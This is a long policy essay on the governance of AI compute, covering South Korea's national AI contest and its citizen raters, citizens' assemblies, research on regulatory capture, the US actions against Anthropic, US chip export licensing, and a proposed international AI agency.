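For the second evaluation of its contest, the South Korean ministry gave 10 of the 100 points to ordinary citizens. Anyone could apply between 28 July and 4 August 2026, and the ministry set quotas by sex and age from the population register (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *'K-AI' 성능 국민이 평가… 정부, 일반 심사단 200명 모집*). About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 at random. After it removed those with conflicts of interest and some others never submitted ratings, 185 took part. Ahn reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, told reporters that officials had also screened for block votes that gave one company only top or bottom marks.

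The panel's work was fairly light. From 8 to 11 August members tried all four models on a computer, using a government guide with suggested prompts, and gave each model one overall mark out of five. They didn't assess images or video. Lee Na-yeon interviewed some of them for *국가대표 AI 먼저 써 봤더니* (2026). One, who had rarely used AI before, gave the highest marks for a convenient interface and well-organised answers, and found it hard to tell the models' strengths apart. Another got a model to swear by asking it to write a character. A panel member also complained that the guidelines were detailed but the form allowed only one mark.

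The ministry maintained that the ratings covered the quality of the models' output and not just the design of the websites, according to Edaily. A single mark doesn't show whether panel members rated the models that way.

Even so, the ratings contain some information. Kim's published totals give averages of 3.79 for LG, 3.77 for SK Telecom, 3.65 for Upstage and 2.85 for Motif. If individual marks typically varied by about one point, a gap between two averages is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 0.2. The panel therefore couldn't separate the first three teams, but it did rate Motif clearly lower. Members knew which company had made each model, so that lower rating may reflect something other than the model's quality.

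The panel didn't change the result, as Ryu said, because LG would have led Motif by 1.3 points even without the citizens' marks.

### What consultations and assemblies change

The Korean panel helped judge finished models under rules that others had written. American agencies have to consult the public on most proposed rules, which lets people comment on the rules themselves. A compute office that had to consult on its scoring formula might have heard about the problem with dividing by 100 before it mattered.

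People who comment on proposed rules are seldom typical of the public. In a 2006 study of comments on a sample of federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change the final rule towards what businesses had asked for. They found no similar movement towards other commenters. Businesses may have more influence because they send more detailed comments, but that would still put a hospital that can't afford to write such comments at a disadvantage.

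Consultation also invites lobbying by sheer number of comments. When the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes, and one student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, which limits the damage. Sticking to this is more important now that AI models can write a million different letters.

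A citizens' assembly is harder to flood with supporters of one side because the organisers choose its members by lot. The members hear from experts and from both sides, discuss the question over several days or weekends and make recommendations. In 2017 South Korea's government used this method to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Of the 471 citizens who completed the process, 59.5% voted to finish them, up from about 37% in the first survey, when more than a third had been undecided. The government resumed construction despite its election promise to stop it.

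Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved a change by 66% to 34% a year later. The usual counterexample is France's climate convention, whose 150 citizens made 149 proposals. President Macron promised to pass on all but three "without a filter", but in 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

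The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed citizens' panels and assemblies in 2020. In about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That share is probably too high, because organisers are more likely to track recommendations that a government has adopted. It also doesn't show that the assemblies caused the policies, since governments often hold one on something they were already inclined to do.

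### Scores or priorities

The experts whom Seo consulted objected to asking 185 people for one mark each because nobody can reproduce an impression. This is a good argument against that method, but it doesn't rule out every role for the public. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue that a model's design is usually too specialised for the public to decide, but that people can still have views on the properties it affects. They would also let the public help decide whether anyone should build a given system at all. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test a procedure on people.

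For compute, this suggests asking citizens about purposes and priorities. They could consider how to divide the chips among health, small companies and a national chatbot, which is not a technical question like whether the hospitals' training plan will work. The nuclear assembly's subject was equally technical, but its members were asked to choose between risks and costs, not to design a reactor.

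Participation is also token if it cannot affect decisions. Ten points out of 100 was a real share of the marks, but the panel had no say in the contest's purpose, which mattered more to Motif than any single rating. A legislature could instead convene 100 citizens before it renews the compute office's mandate, ask them to divide the chips among four or five purposes, and require the responsible minister to answer each recommendation in writing within 60 days.

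The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who weren't chosen for an assembly have no more reason to defer to it than to any other group of strangers. The assembly should therefore advise, and the legislature should decide, because voters can remove legislators. Another reason to limit the assembly to advice is that its votes depend partly on who happens to be selected. In a random group of 100, a vote of 55 to 45 could easily have gone the other way with different members, so it is a poor basis for fixing a share at 30% rather than 25%. A vote of 80 to 20 is much stronger evidence of what informed citizens would want.

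Whoever runs the assembly can steer it through the choice of question and speakers. To limit this, legislators from several parties could choose the speakers jointly, and the organisers could publish all the briefing material. Cost isn't a serious obstacle, since the nuclear exercise reportedly cost about 4.6 billion won, a little over a tenth of what the government is spending on chips for one team in the current contest.

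## Finding and limiting capture

Political scientists say a public body is captured when companies steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. Captured officials may break no rule, so capture is easy to miss. For example, an auditor can confirm that the National Compute Office applied its scoring formula correctly without noticing that one applicant persuaded officials to adopt that formula. People who dislike a decision can just as easily allege capture.

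### How officials come to favour applicants

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why companies have an advantage over the public in lobbying: their gains are concentrated, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Suppose the office wastes $30 million of chips on a weak project in a country of 50 million people. The winning company could sensibly spend several million dollars lobbying for that award. Each citizen loses 60 cents, so almost nobody will give up an afternoon to oppose it. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

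Sam Peltzman showed in 1976 why an industry doesn't get everything it wants. Politicians also need voters, so they stop granting favours when the next one would lose them more support than it gains. Publicity is therefore useful. Nobody notices 60 cents, but a newspaper story about the hospitals that lost their chips to the weak project could turn voters against a minister.

Officials also depend on companies for information. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a company knows about its costs. Suppose a company asks for 2,000 chips but needs only 1,000, and only the office's engineers could discover this. If the spare chips are worth $15 million, the company would spend up to that amount to keep the engineers quiet. The legislature can reward staff who uncover such facts, or reduce what companies gain by hiding them,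 for instance by making all awards smaller.

Officials who stay quiet are often rewarded with a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but a job offer does not. An official only has to notice that lenient predecessors now work for the companies they dealt with. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, describes the threat of a lawsuit as another means of influence, which favours companies that can afford to sue.

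Some officials are captured without any reward. The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt the views of people they admire or meet often. For example, an official who trained as an engineer at a large laboratory and talks to its staff every week may sincerely believe that only large teams are worth funding.

Politicians can steer a public body too. A minister who controls its budget or its leaders can reward allies with chips and punish critics by having their applications refused. Punishing one company also warns its rivals against criticism, and if the warning works, the minister does not have to punish anyone else.

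### A standard of proof

In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney, who worked for railroads, advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the commission that regulated them. Olney expected the commission to become more inclined with age "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture.

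They find the same weakness in much later research, which infers capture from the fact that a company gained. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss would require three things from anyone who alleges capture:

- a definition of the public interest that evidence could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
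- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes are one place to look for the public interest. If the law reserves 30% of the office's chips for health and public-interest science and only 12% go there, policy has shifted. If minutes show that chatbot companies persuaded officials to count any chatbot that answers medical questions as a health project, the third condition is met as well. But if the share fell because few hospitals applied, the chatbot companies benefited without capturing the office.

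The standard is deliberately strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead people to miss real cases. The standard fits cultural capture particularly badly, because a company may do nothing improper to win over an official who already admires it. Evidence that falls short of the standard therefore doesn't clear a public body of suspicion. A legislature should need much less evidence to open an inquiry than to conclude that capture took place.

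Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a licensing office prevents $100 million of harm a year. If industry influence costs the public $30 million a year, the office is still worth having, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If it costs $130 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with a new office or no licensing at all. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. They have doubts even about their best American candidate for a fully proven case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until deregulation.

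### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best measurement of capture through later jobs comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over one million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. These firms are mostly law firms that file applications for inventors.

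Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of a firm's 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 if the firm later hired them. The patent office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not simply have picked the strongest applications. The patents they granted to future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

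An examiner might favour a firm and later join it for the same innocent reason, such as shared technical taste. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this and found that examiners were also more generous, by 6.2–11%, to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which suggests that they wanted to please any firm there that might hire them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office did not.

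Studies of other agencies have found different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the US financial regulator hired its harsher lawyers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects vary by agency. A compute office resembles the patent office in one important way, because its staff also judge applications from organisations that might hire them.

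### Hospitals that can object to new hospitals

About 35 American states have certificate-of-need laws, under which a company must convince officials that an area needs a new hospital or more beds before building them. Existing hospitals can usually object. A training licence would work similarly if OpenAI could oppose Motif's application by arguing that the country already had enough models.

Lawmakers meant these laws to restrain costs and to protect hospitals that treat poor patients. Thomas Stratmann and Jacob Russ (2014) compared states and found that those with the laws had about 99 fewer hospital beds per 100,000 people, against a national average of 362. They found no sign that these states provided more care to patients who couldn't pay. Sallyanne Payton and Rhoda Powsner (1980) documented how hospital associations campaigned for the laws, which is evidence of intent and action.

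The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, but states with such laws may differ from others in ways that also affect hospital numbers. The benefit of repeal is also less clear than the number of missing beds suggests. When Pennsylvania let its law lapse in 1996, more hospitals began offering heart surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found in 2010 that patients moved to better surgeons, but the gain roughly equalled the cost of the extra programmes.

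### AI companies and policy

Research on AI companies is at a much earlier stage. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews help in deciding where to look for capture, but they are based on opinions and can't establish how often influence changed a rule.

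The volume of lobbying is easier to measure. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. These counts don't show whether the lobbying changed any policy.

In 2023 *Time* published documents in which OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final AI Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, though it imposes separate duties on their developers. The law ended up closer to OpenAI's position, but several governments also wanted lighter rules, so the documents can't establish how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

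### South Korea's chip suppliers

Two of the contestants in South Korea's contest, SK Telecom and Naver, were also suppliers. For the first round, the government rented chips from them, the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s, and gave the chips to the other three teams, according to Kan and colleagues. Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reports a rental budget of 31 billion won per team for the second half of 2025. In return for the rental business, SK Telecom and Naver received no government chips until the second half of 2026.

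A ministry that depends on a competing company for chips may hesitate to eliminate it from the competition. The company also runs the machines on which its rivals train. SK Telecom planned to develop its own entry on Haein, a cluster of more than 1,000 B200s that, according to Edaily, also supports the government's project. If rivals used the same cluster, SK Telecom's engineers would have had to decide whose training run to restore first after a fault.

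The way SK Telecom won the supply contract also drew complaints. Government tenders for GPUs in January 2024 and January 2025 had required a security certificate. RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom wins government AI bid in Korea* reports that the ministry dropped that requirement from a 150 billion won tender in May 2025 and accepted an equivalent security plan instead. SK Telecom, which had suffered a serious hack that year, was the only leading bidder without the certificate. Competitors who had paid for certification felt penalised. The ministry denied favouring the company and pointed out that it had already ordered the chips.

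By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public interest is fairly clear: secure machines and a fair contest for the best models. The ministry relaxed a rule, and the change helped SK Telecom. But an equivalent plan may have been just as secure, every bidder had the same option, and there is no public evidence that SK Telecom asked for the change.

The evidence that the leases influenced the contest is weaker still. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry eliminated Naver in the first round, although Naver was one of its two suppliers. The ministry could have been lenient, because it decided only after the teams had submitted their models that even minor components had to be trained from scratch. But the elimination doesn't prove that the leases had no influence, since Naver had used parts of a Chinese model and keeping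 it in would have been hard to defend. In the second round, SK Telecom would have kept its place even if the ministry had rescaled the benchmark or dropped the user ratings.

The ministry could settle most of this by publishing who asked to make the certificate optional, and when. It could also release the service records for the rented chips, which would show whether rivals' machines failed more often or took longer to repair.

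### The claim of retaliation against Anthropic

The American case concerns politicians, so the test has to examine the intent and actions of officials rather than companies. The laws behind the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic are meant to protect government systems from sabotage and similar interference. President Trump's order went much further and also covered agencies with no security role. Defense Secretary Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

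Judge Lin had to decide why the government acted. In a First Amendment retaliation case, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. But according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military had accepted similar restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 24 February Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, which would have treated Claude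 as essential. The memorandum justifying the designation then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Punishing a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms isn't necessarily punishing it for criticism. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes this distinction, but describes the attacks by Trump and Hegseth on the company's "rhetoric" as close to an admission that speech was part of the reason for the punishment.

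The D.C. Circuit, which upheld the other designation, accepted the Pentagon's account. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read the statute as concerning a supplier's conduct, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the statute at hostile actors who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, worries that ordinary contract restrictions could now make any supplier a risk under the statute.

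There is much less evidence that the June export controls were retaliation for Anthropic's criticism than there is for the ban. The government was fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the controls, and the Cato Institute says that the government justified them with verbal evidence and that no expert evaluation was reported. But officials acted after Amazon's researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards, lifted the controls within three weeks, and asked OpenAI to limit a release in the same month. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. No official is on record linking the controls to Anthropic's criticism, as Hegseth did with the ban in February.

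| Claim | Established | Only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| The Korean ministry favoured its chip suppliers | SK Telecom and Naver supplied chips while competing; the ministry relaxed a rule before SK Telecom won the tender | That the ministry relaxed the rule for SK Telecom, or that the leases affected the scores |
| The February ban and the designations punished Anthropic's speech | Officials publicly attacked the company's stance; one court found retaliation and another rejected the claim under a different law | That the Pentagon would have spared a company that refused the same terms quietly |
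| The June export controls were retaliation | The government imposed them during a legal fight with the company, after an outside report about its model | That the dispute was a reason for them |

### Warning signs that outsiders can count

Repeat wins are the easiest sign of capture to count and also the easiest to misread. In August 2026 SK Telecom was one of three teams out of four to survive the national contest. Ten days later it was one of three winners among six bidders for a public AI service (Financial News, *SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT Selected for 'Everyone's AI' Project*, 2026). If the ministry had drawn lots, SK Telecom's chance of winning both would have been 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, so two wins are very weak evidence of capture. In September it lost a contest for a cybersecurity model to Naver (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*,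 2026). A long run of wins by one company would deserve a closer look, though a very good company would also win repeatedly.

Staff moves are worth recording for the same reason. The office could list every official who joins an applicant within two years and compare the scores that official gave the new employer with those of other reviewers. But it could not repeat the patent study, because it would make too few decisions. If reviewers normally approved half of all applications and approved 15% more from future employers, the office would need about 700 decisions on each group to detect the difference reliably. At 50 applications a year, that would take 28 years. The office can still use a suspicious difference in scores as a reason to read the file, but not as a substitute for reading it.

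Changes made to criteria after lobbying are easier to trace, provided that the office publishes each draft and each company's comments. Anyone can then count how many changes each company requested and received. In the first Korean evaluation, the ministry agreed benchmarks with the companies, including some specific to each team. Asia Business Daily reported that an official acknowledged concern that these might favour certain companies but said that they had not. Publishing every team's result with and without its own benchmark would let others check that claim.

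Each exception should be listed publicly with the rule, the beneficiary and the reason. Readers could then judge the reason given for the relaxed security certificate. Unwritten criteria are harder to detect. Kan and colleagues heard that expert reviewers worried foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, although the contest required every team to publish its technology openly. If that worry affected the scores, Motif had no chance to answer it. Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons before scoring would make such criteria easier to find.

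### Safeguards and what they cost

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their patent findings alone that officials need a cooling-off period, which would bar them for a year or two from joining companies they have dealt with. A ban can deter talented people from taking the public job, and examiners may work harder if they hope to move to a better one later.

The cost would be greater for AI, where the pay gap is wider. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 at the compute office and could earn $600,000 at a laboratory. A one-year ban on joining the laboratory costs the engineer $450,000. If the office paid the old salary during the ban, it would spend $150,000 on every leaver and still leave most of the loss with the engineer. The office might end up with reviewers whom no laboratory wants to hire, and they would be less able to notice when a company has requested twice the chips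 it needs.

A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. US officials already may not work on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, and the office could add a duty to report any approach from an applicant. This rule would miss some of the effect, because the patent examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. Assigning applications at random within small groups of specialists would at least stop officials from choosing to review a likely employer, though the best-qualified reviewer sometimes wouldn't get the file.

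Barring suppliers from competing would have removed the Korean conflict of interest, but the ministry would have lost either two of its five teams or the two companies that had chips ready to rent. It could instead have signed leases that continued regardless of the contest's results, so that eliminating a supplier from the contest didn't endanger the supply of chips. An outside engineer could also have monitored faults and kept the suppliers' staff away from rivals' data. Hiring one for a handful of clusters would probably cost far less than 1% of the 31 billion won that the ministry budgeted to rent one team's chips.

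The office's dependence on applicants for information is harder to fix, because it needs to talk to them. A public log of meetings lets others see who has access, though companies may share less if every conversation becomes known. The office can also pay for a second opinion. A small public advocate, with perhaps four staff and a right to see the files, could argue against the largest awards before the board decides. The advocate would need a budget that the office can't cut, and its objections would sometimes delay good projects.

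None of these measures stops a minister who wants to punish a critic. Protecting officials from dismissal helps where the constitution allows it. Elsewhere, the law can require a signed finding before any restriction on a company takes effect, and require officials to record every instruction from a minister or the White House about a named company. Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment on 27 February 2026, and the Pentagon wrote its justification for designating the company in March. A rule requiring the finding first would have forbidden that sequence. In a real emergency the requirement could delay action by hours, so the finding might have to be a single page, with the full evidence due within a few days.

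## Answering to people in other countries

Logs, signed findings and cooling-off rules mostly help people who live under the government that made the decision. Suppose instead that the hospitals are in Thailand and want to rent 2,000 H100s from a local data-centre company. Since 19 November 2026, the company's supplier has needed a US export licence for such chips, even those made in Taiwan, because US law covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If US officials refuse the licence, the hospitals may never train their model, and Thai voters cannot remove anyone responsible.

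### How the United States licenses chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licences. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications, and disagreements can go up through a series of committees to the president.

The criteria depend on the chip and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse a license to export any advanced chip to China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on its performance scale and have memory below a set speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review because it scores about 15,840, the same as the H100. The B200, which South Korea's finalists use, scores about 36,000, so BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license.

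The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order, and that it will ship China no more than half as many chips of that model as it has shipped for use in the United States. A company that has shipped 200,000 H200s for American use could sell up to 100,000 to China. None of the conditions addresses how a refusal affects the buyer.

BIS made this rule without inviting comments beforehand, as the 2018 export control law allows. The law also keeps most licence applications confidential, and an exporter that is refused a licence can rarely take BIS to court.

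On 19 November, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that outsiders rarely see. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 130 days, so BIS was deciding whether Tencent could train a very large model.

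Mast's committee objected that BIS had approved chip exports to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. This kind of oversight encourages officials to refuse more licences. Nvidia can lobby for approvals, but a foreign buyer that BIS turned down has no representative in Congress.

### A second gate in Beijing

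An American licence to export AI chips to China doesn't guarantee delivery. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips*, reports that the released records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and mark their entries "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible and pointed to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing.

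The Chinese government has its own approval process for chip purchases. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies must tell officials how many chips they want and why. The total may stay below 200,000, less than a quarter of what BIS approved. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) think Beijing wants to ease a shortage of training compute without giving up on making its own chips.

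ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200 chips in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than five years on 10,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance must stay outside mainland China.

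These are press reports, some second-hand, so their figures are less certain than the American ones. If the reports are right, the Chinese government limited Tencent more tightly than the US did. China holds no competitive national elections, so Tencent's engineers can't vote out the officials in either government who set these limits.

### Five countries and an exception

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia, and American officials suspect it of passing some of the chips to China. The new US rule blocks much of this renting (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other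 countries under a US arms embargo. "Large" means a combined score above 12 million.

That is about 760 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a full year, roughly a seventieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The rule therefore covers customers with far less compute than frontier training uses.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient is American-owned. The Thai hospitals could still rent from an American cloud company's data centre in Thailand, but its local competitor would have to wait for a licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) predicts the same two-tier market in Singapore. The Singaporean government said it was studying the rule and talking to US officials about how its companies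 could keep "trusted access".

It isn't obvious which officials Singapore should be talking to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. One expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, in which it is hard to tell who is responsible for a decision because many people contributed to it. Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

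The United Arab Emirates got very different treatment in July, when the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) let the country's government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule cites military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027, or apply to keep their approval.

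The UAE clearly has influence over the US government, but it gained that influence by bargaining. Nobody had to explain to Thailand why the UAE's safeguards were good enough and Thailand's were not.

### Who can question the licensor

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguish a delegation model of accountability, in which power-holders answer to the people who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. These two groups overlap in South Korea's contest, because Motif's staff can vote in the country's elections, but they barely overlap in the case of American chip licences.

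Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The table applies them to BIS.

| Mechanism | Who can use it on BIS | What a foreign buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The president and the Commerce Secretary | Ask its own government to lobby them |
| Supervisory | Congressional committees | Find a member willing to raise the case |
| Fiscal | Congress, through the budget | Nothing |
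| Legal | US courts, on narrow grounds | Support a lawsuit by an American supplier or customer |
| Market | Customers who switch supplier | Buy non-American chips, if they are good enough |
| Peer | Governments that run similar export controls | Ask its own government to join them |
| Reputational | Allies, industry and the press | Protest |

Foreigners sometimes reach an American court through a company that operates both in the United States and in their own country. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models during the June shutdown. The government lifted those controls within days of the lawsuit, so the court may have little left to decide. International courts offer less recourse. When China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States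 replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions.

Market pressure falls mainly on Nvidia, which loses sales when Chinese customers turn to domestic chips. Nvidia may then press BIS to approve more exports, but this does little to help a Thai hospital that wants chips this year.

Other governments have more influence if the United States needs something from them. The Dutch government can restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, so American officials have to persuade it. Thailand controls nothing comparable.

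Protest has helped to stop a rule at least once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The change of administration was also part of the reason.

### The case for answering only to voters at home

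Many people think a security decision should answer only to the state's own voters. John Moolenaar, a member of Congress who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as a step towards keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). American voters would suffer if a hostile army used American chips against them. The rule also openly aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and a government can't sensibly ask an opponent to approve a measure meant to weaken it.

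The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. American interest rates affect Brazilian farmers, for example, but few people think those farmers should help choose the Federal Reserve's governors.

These are good arguments against giving outsiders a vote, but weaker ones against giving them reasons and a chance to reply, especially when American law binds them directly rather than only affecting them. Under the November rule, for example, a Malaysian company needs a US licence to switch 1,000 of its own B200s in Malaysia from a local customer to a Chinese one, even if it had no part in the original export.

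The argument also depends on American voters being able to judge what BIS does. They didn't learn how many chips it had approved for China until almost a year after the first approvals, and then only because Mast published the records. They couldn't comment on the November rule before it took effect either.

The US government could explain its list of five countries without giving up the decision. It could publish an estimate of how many chips have been diverted through each country, the conditions for leaving the list, and a date for reviewing the list. Singapore could then dispute the estimate or fix the problem. If part of the evidence came from informants, officials could give the Singaporean government a summary, much as the National Compute Office did for the hospitals. The estimates would have to be rough, because smugglers might learn a little from them about which routes officials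 watch.

### An international agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly, promote research and share the benefits. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries certified by the agency could import advanced chips.

Under certification, a refused country would know what to change. If Thailand lacked a certified system, its parliament could pass a law creating one. But the Thai hospitals would lose their chips because of their government's failure, which they couldn't correct themselves.

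Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps of chip production have only one to three suppliers, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The same concentration leaves importing countries with fewer alternative suppliers if the system treats them unfairly.

The institutional model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Its board has 35 governments with one vote each. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. The board appoints the director general with the members' approval.

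The International Atomic Energy Agency has some independence from its powerful members. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The finding was correct and contradicted the American case for war. The United States invaded anyway and later tried to prevent ElBaradei's reappointment, but found too little support.

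Under a different appointment rule, one country can stop a body from working. The World Trade Organization chooses the judges of its appeals body by consensus, so the United States could block every new appointment. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal.

The IAEA's record on inspections is mixed. Before 1991 it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme because inspectors mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. A country can take many disputes about its inspections to arbitration, but it can't appeal a finding like the one against Iran.

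For the Thai hospitals, the more serious flaw in this model is that it mainly inspects importing countries, not the governments that can refuse to supply them. IAEA inspectors mainly examine countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose. The governments that sell nuclear technology set their export conditions separately, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency with the same design would inspect Thailand's data centres but have no power to review an American refusal. To answer to importers as well, the agency would need the power to hear a certified country's complaint about a refused licence, and exporting countries would have to reply with reasons, perhaps within 60 days. The United States might agree in return for inspections of foreign data centres that its own officials can't enter.

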